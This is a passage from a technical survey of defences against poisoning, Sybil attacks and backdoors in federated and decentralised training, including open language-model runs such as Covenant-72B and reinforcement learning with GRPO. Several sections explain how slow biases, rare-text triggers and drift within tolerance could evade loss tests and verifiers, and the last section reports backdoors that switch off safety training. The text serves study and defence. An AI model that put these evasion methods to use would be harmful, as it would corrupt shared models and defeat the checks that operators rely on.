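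Attackers can also become over-represented if senders choose who receives their models. In epidemic learning, which de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed in 2023, each peer sends its model to a few random peers in every round and averages the models it receives. If 900 honest peers each send to 15 others, a peer receives about 13.5 honest models per round. But 100 malicious peers could ignore the limit and send to everyone, which would make 88 per cent of the models a peer receives malicious. Peers would need to limit whose models they accept, for instance by requesting models only from peers they chose themselves.

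GRANITE, which Belal, Maouche and colleagues proposed in 2025, connects sampling with learning more directly. Each peer keeps a record of the identifiers it has met, which gradually reduces the attacker's influence on its choice of neighbours. It also estimates how many of its neighbours are malicious and filters their models more or less strictly as a result. Belal, Maouche and colleagues report that training still converged with up to 30 per cent of peers malicious. This result is more relevant than a count of malicious identifiers, but a model can converge and still contain a backdoor.

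Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, adapted FoolsGold's similarity check to networks where a peer may have only one Sybil among its neighbours. In their method, SybilWall, each peer signs the running total of its models and sends it to its neighbours, along with a signed total from some other peer. A total that has travelled $d$ steps gets a weight of

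$$\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

when the peer chooses which one to pass on. With $\lambda = 0.8$, each extra step reduces the weight by 55 per cent. A peer can therefore notice that its neighbour's models match those of a Sybil elsewhere in the network. It uses totals from distant peers only for comparison and averages only its neighbours' models with its own.

The tests used 99 honest peers with very uneven data. When each honest peer had four links to Sybils, most of the older rules failed, but FoolsGold and SybilWall were largely unaffected. Between 0.1 and 2 Sybil links per honest peer, adding more links made the attack less successful because SybilWall had more matching pairs to find. But SybilWall can't stop a lone attacker, and backdoors kept getting stronger over 1,450 rounds. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training once accuracy levels off, before the backdoor has had time to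 grow. This would help against slow poisoning, but peers would have to recognise when accuracy has levelled off.

SybilWall compares whole models because a peer cannot reliably calculate its neighbour's update. The peer would need to know which model the neighbour started from, and a Sybil could lie about this to make two identical models look like the results of different updates. Comparing whole models works only if the Sybils send similar ones. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, which may not be true of an attacker that can rent computers.

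SybilWall also requires every peer to have at least one honest neighbour, so its similarity check still depends on good sampling. If 10 per cent of a view is malicious, the chance that eight random neighbours are all malicious is one in 100 million. That chance rises to 12 per cent if 77 per cent of the view is malicious, as in the Brahms simulation.

Bristle, which Verbraeken, de Vos and Pouwelse proposed in 2021, relies more on each peer's own data. Peers start with a pretrained network and share only its final layer. Each peer first uses distance to choose among the models it receives, then tests the chosen models on its own data, separately for each class. This can reveal a neighbour whose model is good at most classes but harmful on one. A peer cannot properly test a class for which it has no examples.

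### Raising the cost of identities

AUPE and Hopper both assume that something else prevents the attacker from creating unlimited identities. SyDeLP, a protocol for decentralised learning, addresses this by making identities more expensive. To reach a share $a$ in a network with $N$ honest peers, an attacker needs

$$\frac{a}{1-a}N$$

identities. For 20 per cent of a network with 1,000 honest peers, that is 250, which would cost around 250 dollars at the price in *Fake or Compromised?*.

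Suppose every identity must solve a puzzle each round that takes one minute of computing. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker would need almost five years of processor time. The 1,000 honest peers would together need 19 years, since they have four times as many identities. The smaller the share an attacker wants, the more unequal this becomes. Puzzles therefore require a lot of computing from honest peers to defend against a gradual attack that can succeed with a small share, and they would exclude honest peers with slow machines. Giving easier puzzles to peers with a good record would be fairer, but an attacker could behave well until its own puzzles became easier.

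### Selecting contributors for the diversity of their data

Some selection methods choose contributors whose updates differ, so that a small selection represents everyone's data. This kind of diversity is not a reliable sign of independence, because contributors with very different data can work for the same attacker, and independent hospitals can have almost the same data.

DivFL, which Balakrishnan, Li and colleagues published in 2022, is designed for a server that can't include every contributor in every round. It looks for a group $S$ that keeps the following total small:

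$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{i\in S}\|g_k-g_i\|$$

where $g_k$ is contributor $k$'s gradient. Each contributor should have a similar one in the selected group. Searching every possible group would take too long, so the server adds one contributor at a time and always chooses the one that lowers the total most.

This gives an outlying attacker an advantage. If an attacker submits −13 alongside the six honest updates from the earlier example (0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2), the server first selects 0.9, which leaves a total distance of 16.5. Selecting −13 next removes 13.9 of that, while selecting the honest 2.2 removes only 1.3. The server therefore selects the attacker second, and the average of the two updates is −6.05. Selecting two contributors at random would include the attacker only 29 per cent of the time.

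An attacker can also get selected by staying close to the centre. In a large model, the malicious updates from *A Little Is Enough* can be closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to one another. A malicious update would then represent the whole group best, and the server would choose it first. Identical copies would not get the attacker a second place, because the first copy already represents the others. To gain more places, the attacker's Sybils would have to send different updates, which would also help them avoid a similarity check.

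Removing outliers first would stop the update of −13, but a filter strict enough to catch subtler attacks would also remove the unusual contributors that the method is meant to include.

### Why useful differences leave room for manipulation

Raynal and Troncoso argue that this problem affects robust learning in general. Ideally, a peer would reject an update based on the largest error the update could cause on any input. The peer can't test every input, so it measures something else, such as the update's distance from a reference.

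Better peer sampling can reduce the number of malicious neighbours, but it does not change how far each one can push a peer's update. Self-centred clipping, a rule for peer-to-peer training, limits that push. It works like centred clipping, except that each peer uses its own update as the centre and clips neighbours' updates to within a distance $\delta$ of it. If $\delta$ is zero, every update becomes the peer's own, so it learns nothing from its neighbours. To learn from an update at distance $D$ without weakening it, the peer has to set $\delta$ to at least $D$. A malicious neighbour can then send an update up to $\delta$ away in any direction. If two of 15 neighbours are malicious and the peer takes a plain average of the clipped updates, they can shift the result by up to $2\delta/15$ in each round.

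Testing an update's effect on data doesn't resolve the conflict either, because the participants that most need updates from others are also the least able to judge them. In Bristle, for example, a peer with no pictures of the digit 7 would benefit most from neighbours that have some, but it could not tell whether their updates would teach it the right label.

The argument shows that some risk remains, but the damage may be small. Honest updates that differ in many directions partly cancel out, and the peer's own training can correct some of what malicious neighbours do. Syros and colleagues used this in a defence that limits the length of neighbours' updates more strictly than that of the peer's own. They set the limits to 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the peer's own. With six of 60 peers malicious and in central positions, the backdoor had a success rate of zero after 200 rounds,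 and accuracy was 96 per cent. With a single limit of 0.25 for all updates, the backdoor worked 40 per cent of the time and the model was much less accurate.

That test used boosted updates and stopped after 200 rounds. A patient attacker who keeps every update below 0.1 could still accumulate drift. Raynal and Troncoso suggest that this risk may be tolerable in advertising but not in medicine or self-driving cars, where a wrong prediction can injure someone.

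## Separate models trained by separate groups of contributors

Clipping, record-keeping and better peer selection can all slow drift, but the remaining drift still reaches everyone because all updates end up in one model or in models that peers keep averaging together. A server can confine the damage by dividing contributors into fixed groups that each train their own model. In the finished system, every model predicts a label and the system outputs the most common one. A malicious contributor may ruin its own group's model, but it can change only that model's vote, however many rounds it joins.

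In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worked out how many malicious contributors such a vote can withstand. In the simpler of their two versions, the server assigns each contributor to a group by hashing their user ID. Contributors cannot change their IDs after registering, so they cannot switch groups. Each group can use any aggregation rule, including plain averaging. The server also fixes the random seeds, so a group with the same honest members always produces the same model.

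### The vote-margin bound

Suppose that without an attack, $n_y$ models vote for the winning label $y$ and $n_z$ vote for the runner-up $z$. If $m$ contributors are malicious, they belong to at most $m$ groups. The other groups produce the same models as before and cast the same votes. In the worst case, all $m$ affected groups switch from $y$ to $z$:

$$n_y' \ge n_y-m, \qquad n_z' \le n_z+m$$

Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so $y$ still wins if $n_y-n_z > 2m$. FLCert settles ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list. Let $t$ be 1 if $z$ comes before $y$ in that list and 0 otherwise. The largest number of malicious contributors that cannot change the result is then

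$$m^* = \left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This formula does not depend on the number of rounds or the size of the malicious updates, so an attacker gains nothing by poisoning the model gradually.

If an operator knows that at most $m$ contributors are malicious and sees a gap of more than $2m$ votes, the bound implies that the label would have been the same without the malicious contributors. This helps against backdoors because the operator can check the gap for each new input without knowing the trigger.

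The bound guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may still be wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which the vote gives the correct label and $m$ malicious contributors could not change it. With 1,000 contributors holding similar data and split into 500 groups, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81 per cent when 100 contributors were malicious. With uneven data, it reached at most 74 per cent. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious contributor.

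### A vote of 90 to 20

Suppose 1,200 contributors form 120 groups of ten. For one picture, 90 models vote for the correct label, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other labels. The gap is 70 votes, so the guarantee covers 35 corrupted groups, or 34 if the tie-break favours the runner-up. With 35 corrupted groups, the two labels could tie at 55 votes each, and with 36 the wrong label could win.

An attacker that registered 240 false identities and spread them evenly would have two in every group, but the guarantee covers at most 60 corrupted groups, even when the vote is unanimous. Far fewer identities would be enough. If the attacker can predict the hash, it can keep registering until it has one identity in each of 36 groups that vote correctly. If the identities land in groups at random, some will share a group or land in one that already votes wrongly, but about 55 would still be enough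 on average, and they would cost only about a dollar each.

An attack that exceeds the guarantee may still fail. The bound assumes that one malicious contributor can control its group's vote, but ten honest members may outweigh two fake ones. They may not withstand a sustained attack, however. Xie and colleagues found that, with the same numbers of genuine and fake contributors, PoisonedFL raised FLCert's error on CIFAR-10 from 38 to 90 per cent.

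### How small the groups have to be

If a fraction $a$ of contributors is malicious and the server assigns contributors to groups at random, a group of $s$ members has no attackers with probability $(1-a)^s$. Even if every clean model gives the right answer, the guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be clean, which limits how large the groups can be.

| Attacker share | Largest group size that keeps most groups clean | Models needed for 1,200 contributors |
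|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 68 | 18 |
| 5% | 13 | 93 |
| 10% | 6 | 200 |
| 20% | 3 | 400 |

Each model therefore learns from very few people. In the test with 500 groups, the average group had two members, and random hashing would leave about 13 per cent of groups with none. Using more groups can protect against more attackers, but each model has less data and makes more mistakes, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. MNIST is easy enough to learn fairly well from two contributors' data, so accuracy would probably fall more on harder tasks.

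Training separate models does not have to mean more work for contributors, since each still trains only one model and small groups converge faster. Cao and colleagues compared a single model with group models. The single model needed about 1,000 rounds with a tenth of contributors in each, while the group models trained for 100 rounds with everyone taking part. Each contributor took part in about 100 rounds either way, and certified accuracy was 73 per cent, just below the maximum of 74. However, the operator has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

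*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) measures how splitting the data affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. In its "pure distributed learning" setup, three, five or seven participants each train a model alone on their own share of the data, using training settings they choose themselves. The system then averages the models' predicted probabilities. Accuracy fell from 87 per cent with three participants to 81 per cent with seven. Seven models each trained on the full dataset reached 94 per cent.

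The study tested resistance to images altered after training, not to poisoning, so it does not show how the models would respond to a malicious participant. The separately trained models classified 60 to 74 per cent of altered images correctly, compared with 31 to 37 per cent for models that shared all the data. Tuning each model separately accounted for most of the improvement, while using different network designs made no significant difference.

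Andreina and colleagues also found that, with three or seven models, averaging probabilities was two or three percentage points more accurate than voting. However, averaging gives a corrupted model more influence, because it can give a wrong label a probability of 1, while honest models are rarely completely certain. Suppose that 120 honest models each give the right label a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2. A vote could withstand the corruption of at least 59 of them, but corrupting 35 would be enough to overturn the average.

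### Mixing different kinds of data in each group

Random groups work less well when contributors hold very different data, because some groups may see few examples of a class. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case in which different types of contributors hold entirely separate classes. Grouping similar contributors makes training smoother but leaves gaps in what the models learn. If one group has only the digits 0 and 1 and another only 2 and 3, a 2 that looks like a 1 gets one vote for 1 and one for 2, because neither model has learned to tell them apart.

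CARVY-FL does the opposite and puts as many types of contributor as possible in each group. Every contributor first trains briefly on its own data, and the server clusters the resulting updates to guess each contributor's type. Nakada and colleagues report that the vote could withstand nearly twice as many malicious contributors as with random groups.

Because the groups now depend on what contributors send, a malicious contributor could fake its first update to look like another type, which might also change which groups honest contributors join. The vote-margin bound assumes all the other groups stay the same, so it does not cover an attack on the grouping itself. Nakada and colleagues say their experiments address this only partially.

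### Letting groups overlap

To withstand $k$ attackers, a majority vote needs at least $2k+1$ separate groups, so with equal groups each model sees at most $1/(2k+1)$ of the data. Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, got around this limit by letting contributors train several models. In one of their designs, six contributors, here called A to F, train three models:

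| Model | Contributors |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | C, D, E, F |

Suppose A plants a backdoor. When the trigger appears, models 1 and 2 give the label A chose and only model 3 gives the right one, so a majority vote would fail. But any single attacker corrupts exactly two models, so the server can infer that the model that disagrees with the other two is correct. Each model learns from four contributors, compared with two if the groups were separate.

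This reasoning assumes that a backdoor works in every model the attacker helps to train and always produces the same label, and that the clean models are accurate. A gradual attacker could exploit the first assumption. If A poisons only model 1, models 2 and 3 both give the right label, and the server wrongly trusts model 1. The same could happen by chance if a slow attack has succeeded in one model but not yet in the other. Qiao and colleagues use a more careful method that estimates how likely each explanation is, but the votes alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

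The number of models also grows quickly with the number of attackers. If each model trains on half of the contributors, six models are enough for two attackers, however many contributors there are. For ten attackers among 100 contributors, the same construction needs 184,756 models.

Qiao and colleagues tested their designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 12 contributors, up to three of them malicious. The six-model design reliably stopped only one attacker, because ordinary mistakes by clean models made two attackers hard to recognise. Another design, with 16 contributors, also identified the attackers. On CIFAR-10 with two attackers, it correctly identified an average of 1.72 and wrongly flagged an average of 0.26 honest contributors. This could help with recovery, since the operator would know whom to exclude, but only after someone had used the trigger.

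### Comparing models instead of voting

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) describes a way to detect poisoning on phones and other small devices by comparing several models. The server trains a few copies of a small language model, such as DistilGPT-2, and picks new contributors for each copy in every round. It regularly measures how far apart the copies' parameters are and how much their losses differ on test prompts. If one copy moves away from the others, the server can restore an earlier version and isolate the contributors it suspects.

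Random selection does not confine an attacker, because it will sooner or later assign the attacker's contributors to every copy. A steady bias then moves all the copies in the same direction, and comparing them cannot reveal a shift they share. The server can detect only the differences that arise when one copy has more malicious contributors than another.

Behfar and Mortier calculate the size of this effect. Let $p$ be the attacker share, $b$ the bias, $n$ the number of updates per copy and $\eta$ the step size. If $V_h$ and $V_m$ are the total variances of honest and malicious updates around their own means, one round of poisoning changes the expected squared distance between two copies by

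$$\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big[p(1-p)\|b\|^2+p(V_m-V_h)\Big]$$

An attack can make the copies more alike. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, all malicious contributors send the same update, so $V_m$ is zero. If 5 per cent of contributors are malicious and they bias every parameter by 0.34 standard deviations, the squared distance between the copies falls by about 4 per cent. Behfar and Mortier acknowledge that coordinated attackers can reduce the signal in this way.

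The simulation had 100 contributors and ran for 20 rounds, using text built from a short list of sentence openings. Detection was measured by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a poisoned case a higher score than a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For backdoors, the AUC was mostly between 0.75 and 0.9, better than for the two other detectors tested. For slow drift, it was typically between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In a separate test with three copies, the server isolated two of them during a slow-drift attack, but only in one of three runs. Twenty rounds is also very short for an attack that may need hundreds.

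### Groups that are not independent

FLCert's bound counts corrupted groups, so it protects well only if corrupting one group does not make the next easier to corrupt. If contributors in every group run the same software, a single malicious update could corrupt all the models at once. Groups can also share a flaw without an attacker, for example if hospitals in every group use the same faulty tool to label their scans. The models would then give the same wrong answer, and the wide gap in the vote would make it look reliable.

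Random assignment makes this worse by spreading related contributors across many groups. If one company runs 36 clinics and the server assigns them at random to 120 groups, a break-in at the company would affect about 31 groups, compared with one if the server put all 36 clinics in the same group. Grouping related contributors together requires the operator to know which ones are related, which an attacker with false identities will try to hide.

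### Why voting is harder for text

Voting suits classification because the models choose from a fixed list of labels, so the server can count how many agree. But two language models can both answer a question correctly without sharing a sentence. If 90 of 120 models write good but different answers and the other 30, which are corrupted, all write the same bad answer, the bad answer gets the most votes.

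The models could vote on one word at a time instead. Cao and colleagues tested FLCert on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with 80,000 users in 500 groups. But honest models may split their votes between words that fit equally well, such as "big" and "large", which narrows the winning word's lead. A longer answer is safe only if the vote on every word is safe. If the guarantee had an independent 99 per cent chance of covering each word, it would cover all the words of a 100-word answer only 37 per cent of the time. Every model would also have to run for every word.

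Some outputs other than labels can also be combined. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains separate groups of agents and uses a majority vote when they choose from a list of actions. It takes the geometric median when an action is a number or a set of numbers, such as a speed. Paragraphs of text have no comparable midpoint, so they can't be combined this way.

Splitting contributors into separate groups also removes one of the main reasons to train a language model together. Volunteers pool their computers because none of them could train a large model alone. With 120 equal groups, each model would get less than 1 per cent of the combined computing power.

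## Checks in open training runs for language models

Projects that train large language models over the internet usually keep a single shared model, because they aim to combine computing power that no participant has alone. They therefore have to check each contribution before it reaches everyone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest such runs used between $6\times10^{22}$ and $6\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest models of the time. These runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

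The main obstacle is bandwidth. Training a 671-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 years if contributors exchanged full gradients after every batch over a typical home connection. They can instead train alone for many steps and then exchange compressed updates, much as in federated averaging. They can also split the model so each holds a few layers or, in reinforcement learning, exchange only text.

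Most early runs admitted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could contribute |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | approved participants |
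| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 0.1 to 0.2 trillion | anyone |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | anyone |

Training Covenant-72B took about $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Its test scores were broadly similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. In one of the smaller runs that Epoch AI lists, the company Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers who each held only part of the model.

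### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, a checking system that pays peers in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both used it.

In each round of Covenant-72B, a peer with at least eight high-end processors trained for 20 minutes on data the system assigned to it. It then divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values, kept the 64 largest in each, rounded them to two bits and uploaded them to cloud storage. A validator, a computer that scores the peers, chose which updates to use. Every peer downloaded the chosen updates and applied their average to its own copy of the model. The exchange took about 70 seconds.

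The validator starts with checks that take little computation. It penalises peers whose updates arrive outside the time window or have the wrong format. In the 2025 version, each peer also sends two parameters from every block of its model, and the validator penalises the peer if these values suggest that its model is more than about three steps out of date. Each failure multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75, so five failures cut that part by about three quarters.

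The main test measures the loss on a small batch of text $D$ before and after applying the peer's update:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(w_t,D)-L(w_t-\beta\Delta_p,D)$$

Here $\Delta_p$ is the old model minus the peer's new one, so the validator subtracts it. This reverses the earlier sign convention. The step $\beta$ is smaller than the training step, which makes the score less noisy. A positive score means the update made the model better at predicting the text.

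These scores vary so much from round to round that the validator relies on rankings instead. For Templar-1B, it tested five peers in each round and entered their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A peer's rating carries over to later rounds, so one lucky batch has little effect on it.

A peer could still earn a good rating by copying someone else's update or by registering twice and sending the same one. The validator therefore compares the improvement on the data it assigned to that peer with the improvement on random data, and keeps a running average of the result:

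$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p+(1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p^{\text{assigned}}-\text{LossScore}_p^{\text{random}}\big)$$

An honest peer should improve the model slightly more on the text it trained on than on other text, so its $\mu_p$ becomes positive. If a peer ignored its assigned data, its $\mu_p$ should end up near zero. The final score is $\mu_p$ multiplied by the peer's rating. FoolsGold looks for copies by comparing updates, whereas this test needs only one update and a record of who received which data.

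For Templar-1B, the validator scaled the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers to the same length, averaged them with equal weights, and kept only the sign of each value in the average. For Covenant-72B, it scaled updates relative to their median length, which serves the same purpose as norm clipping, and used at most 20 per round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 contributed to the model. At least 70 different peers took part over the run.

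### Which slow biases could pass a test of average loss

In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious peers may go undetected. Their simulations included one peer with twice the usual amount of data and another that had fallen three steps behind, but none that poisoned its updates. The 2026 paper evaluates the finished model on standard benchmarks and measures participation and communication speed. The scoring formula suggests which biases could get through, but these experiments tested none of them.

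Suppose a malicious peer trains honestly, which gives a useful update $u$, and then adds a small bias $b$. For a small step, its score is approximately

$$\text{LossScore}_p \approx \beta\,\nabla L\cdot u+\beta\,\nabla L\cdot b$$

A bias at right angles to the gradient does not lower the peer's score, as in *ByGARS*, because the second term is zero. The approximation leaves out a small penalty that depends on the curvature of the loss, but that penalty is also close to zero in a flat direction, where honest contributors pull the model back least.

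A bias that affects only rare text can pass the loss test even if it is harmful there. Suppose it changes how the model continues a phrase that appears once in every million tokens. A test batch of 100,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. If the phrase does appear once, even a very large increase of 5 in the loss on the next token raises the batch average by only 0.00005. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the test data, the loss test cannot measure the backdoor.

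Comparing a peer's loss on assigned data with its loss on random data would not reveal such a bias, because the bias changes both losses by about the same amount. The peer would still pass, because it would have trained on its assigned data.

Ranking also lets a peer offset the effect of a bias on its score by processing more data. In the simulation, the peer that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outscored one that processed 400,000. An attacker that processed more tokens than honest peers could therefore introduce a bias that raises the average loss and still rank above them.

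Scaling the updates limits how much one peer can change the model in a round. With an average of 16.9 contributors, each had about 6 per cent of the weight. At the published batch sizes, a round covered about 200 million tokens, so Covenant-72B needed roughly 5,500 rounds. A peer selected in all of them could in theory have moved the model by at most about 320 times the length of a typical update, if honest peers never reversed the movement. A peer that put its whole update into a bias would score badly, but even a tenth of that distance would be a large change.

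A peer can also exploit its existing rating between tests, a weakness that Gauntlet shares with other reputation scores. For Templar-1B, the validator tested 5 peers per round but combined 15 updates, so it used at least 10 updates without running the loss test on them in that round.

False identities cost much more in these runs than the dollar each given in *Fake or Compromised?*, because every peer needs powerful hardware. Templar-1B's payment formula also discouraged people from splitting their hardware between several identities, because it squared the scores before dividing the reward. But the validator gave every selected peer the same weight in the average, so an attacker seeking influence rather than payment would gain by running several peers, each just good enough to be selected.

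### Checking what passes between pipeline stages

Covenant-72B required each peer to hold the whole model, which excludes anyone with a single consumer graphics card. In pipeline training, each worker holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The worker receives the intermediate values, or activations, from the stage before, applies its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients then travel back through the stages. Several workers usually hold copies of each stage and process different batches.

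Robust aggregation cannot check these signals, because each one goes straight into the next stage without being averaged with others. A corrupted activation also distorts all later calculations, so an honest worker at a later stage may look malicious. One solution is to have a second worker repeat every calculation. In a comparison in *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), this caught every attack but halved training speed.

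Their own method puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations it has accepted:

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average over the workers at that stage and $\beta$ is 0.9. It keeps a similar average for gradients. It then measures how far each worker's signal is from the running average in four ways, including the share of values with the opposite sign. The tolerance for each measure depends on how widely recent accepted signals varied, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms rare.

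When a worker fails a check, the verifier signals later stages not to flag their own workers for the same batch, and it replaces the affected gradients with the stored average gradient. It bans a worker after five violations or a single extreme one. After 100 consecutive steps without a violation, it removes one violation from the worker's record.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 128 workers in 16 stages of eight. Two workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of these were active at once. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of banned workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that the verifiers banned. The score is 100 per cent when both shares are 100 per cent. Without an attack, the final loss was about 3.82.

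| Attack | F1 score | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations with subtle noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients 100 steps old | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The verifiers caught all the attacks that would have ruined training, but missed some that did moderate damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks as limited, but a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 54 equally likely tokens instead of 46. Training lasted only 5,000 steps, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would close or widen in a full run.

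Detection was weaker in the largest test, in which 176 workers trained a 4-billion-parameter model. The F1 score was 79.6 per cent, and the verifiers missed nearly a third of the malicious workers. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

These results depended on the verifiers' memory of earlier rounds. When the verifiers compared each signal with the current round's average alone, the F1 score for detecting activations 100 steps out of date fell to 37.5 per cent, mainly because they banned honest workers, and the loss rose to 6.25.

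One test came closer to gradual poisoning. The attackers knew the method, kept their own running average and sent signals that drifted from that average towards a fixed target. The verifiers caught all the attackers, and the loss stayed at 3.82 to 3.84. But without a defence, the same attack raised the loss to almost 7.8, so it was far from subtle. An attacker that drifted much more slowly would be harder to detect.

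Such an attacker could also shift the running average, because accepted malicious signals become part of it. Suppose two of a stage's eight workers always send signals at the edge of the tolerance $\tau$, all in the same direction, while the centre of the honest signals stays fixed. By the limit that Kloft and Laskov found for their detector, the running average then settles a third of $\tau$ from that centre. In practice, the centre may also move, because the honest workers' layers keep learning from data that include the biased signals. The tolerance could change too, because it depends on what the verifiers have recently accepted.

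Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that attacks within a fixed tolerance leave the model in a region around a good solution, and that the size of this region is proportional to the tolerance. The proof requires an honest majority at every stage. For random assignment of workers, they give a limit on the total number of malicious workers $b$ that ensures this with probability $1-\epsilon$:

$$b\le\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

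where $p$ is the number of stages and $d$ the number of workers at each. With 16 stages, eight workers at each and $\epsilon=0.01$, the right-hand side is negative, so the guarantee does not cover even one malicious worker. With 16 workers at each stage, it covers five out of 256. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious workers at each stage. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and the assignment were random, at least one stage would lack an honest majority in more than 80 per cent of runs.

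The method also needs verifiers that the operator controls and a starting period with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in these tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this is practical, because a verifier needs no graphics processor and costs about an eighth as much per hour as a worker. They do not claim that the method stops backdoors.

### When peers exchange text instead of updates

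After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers often improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several responses to each question and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, training raises or lowers the probability of every token in it according to

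$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Writing responses is easy to share out, and peers need to exchange only text. Epoch AI gives INTELLECT-2 as the largest example in its 2025 review, with more than 800 machines helping to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

The weakness is that a response gets a single reward for all its tokens. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested responses that had the right answer but also contained unwanted text. Honest peers rewarded these responses and learned the unwanted text along with the rest. This corresponds to a flat direction in the earlier one-parameter model, because the reward does not depend on the unwanted text and training on correct answers therefore does not reverse the change.

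In the main experiments, malicious peers produced a quarter of the responses, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded quickly, with some reaching a 100 per cent success rate in as few as 50 iterations. Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One rejects a response if any of its tokens was not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point, and works only if all peers have the same model. The other uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether each response is correct and free of malicious content.

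| What honest models learned | No defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | almost 100% of responses | stopped | stopped |
| False arithmetic | about 90% | not stopped | worked until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Code that loads an attacker's library | over 50% | stopped | stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | not stopped | not stopped |

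The token check missed the false arithmetic because the wrong digit was still among the model's 50 most likely choices. The long answers came from the model itself, so every token looked normal. A length limit would help, but it would have to allow for questions that need long answers. If all peers used the same model and published their random settings, others could in principle reproduce each response exactly, although Blagoev and colleagues did not test this.

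Responses that the judge rejected got no reward, so honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic. When prompted to reason before deciding, the judge accepted less than 4 per cent of responses with the irrelevant phrase, but only 75 per cent of honest, high-quality solutions. Without that instruction, it accepted 95 per cent of the honest solutions and 86 per cent of the responses with the phrase. A 32-billion-parameter judge was better at recognising honest work but still accepted 37 per cent of responses with the phrase.

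None of the attackers tried to fool either defence. A judge that reads text from strangers may follow instructions hidden in it, and Blagoev and colleagues leave such attacks for future work.

The attacks' success also depended on how peers divided the work. The attack that added a phrase failed at very low attacker shares when several peers answered each question. The false-arithmetic attack remained almost as successful at lower shares when each peer chose its own questions and wrote the whole group of responses. Mixing contributors within each group is therefore an easy precaution, and one of the few cases here where having independent contributors directly limits the damage.

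### Backdoors in distributed language models

Two studies from 2026 found that a single participant can plant a backdoor that turns off a language model's safety training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker that controlled only one middle stage of a pipeline. The trigger lowered the share of safe responses from 80 to 6 per cent, while the model still did well at the task it was being trained on. The backdoor still worked in about 60 per cent of cases after further safety training, so an operator cannot rely on later honest training to remove it.

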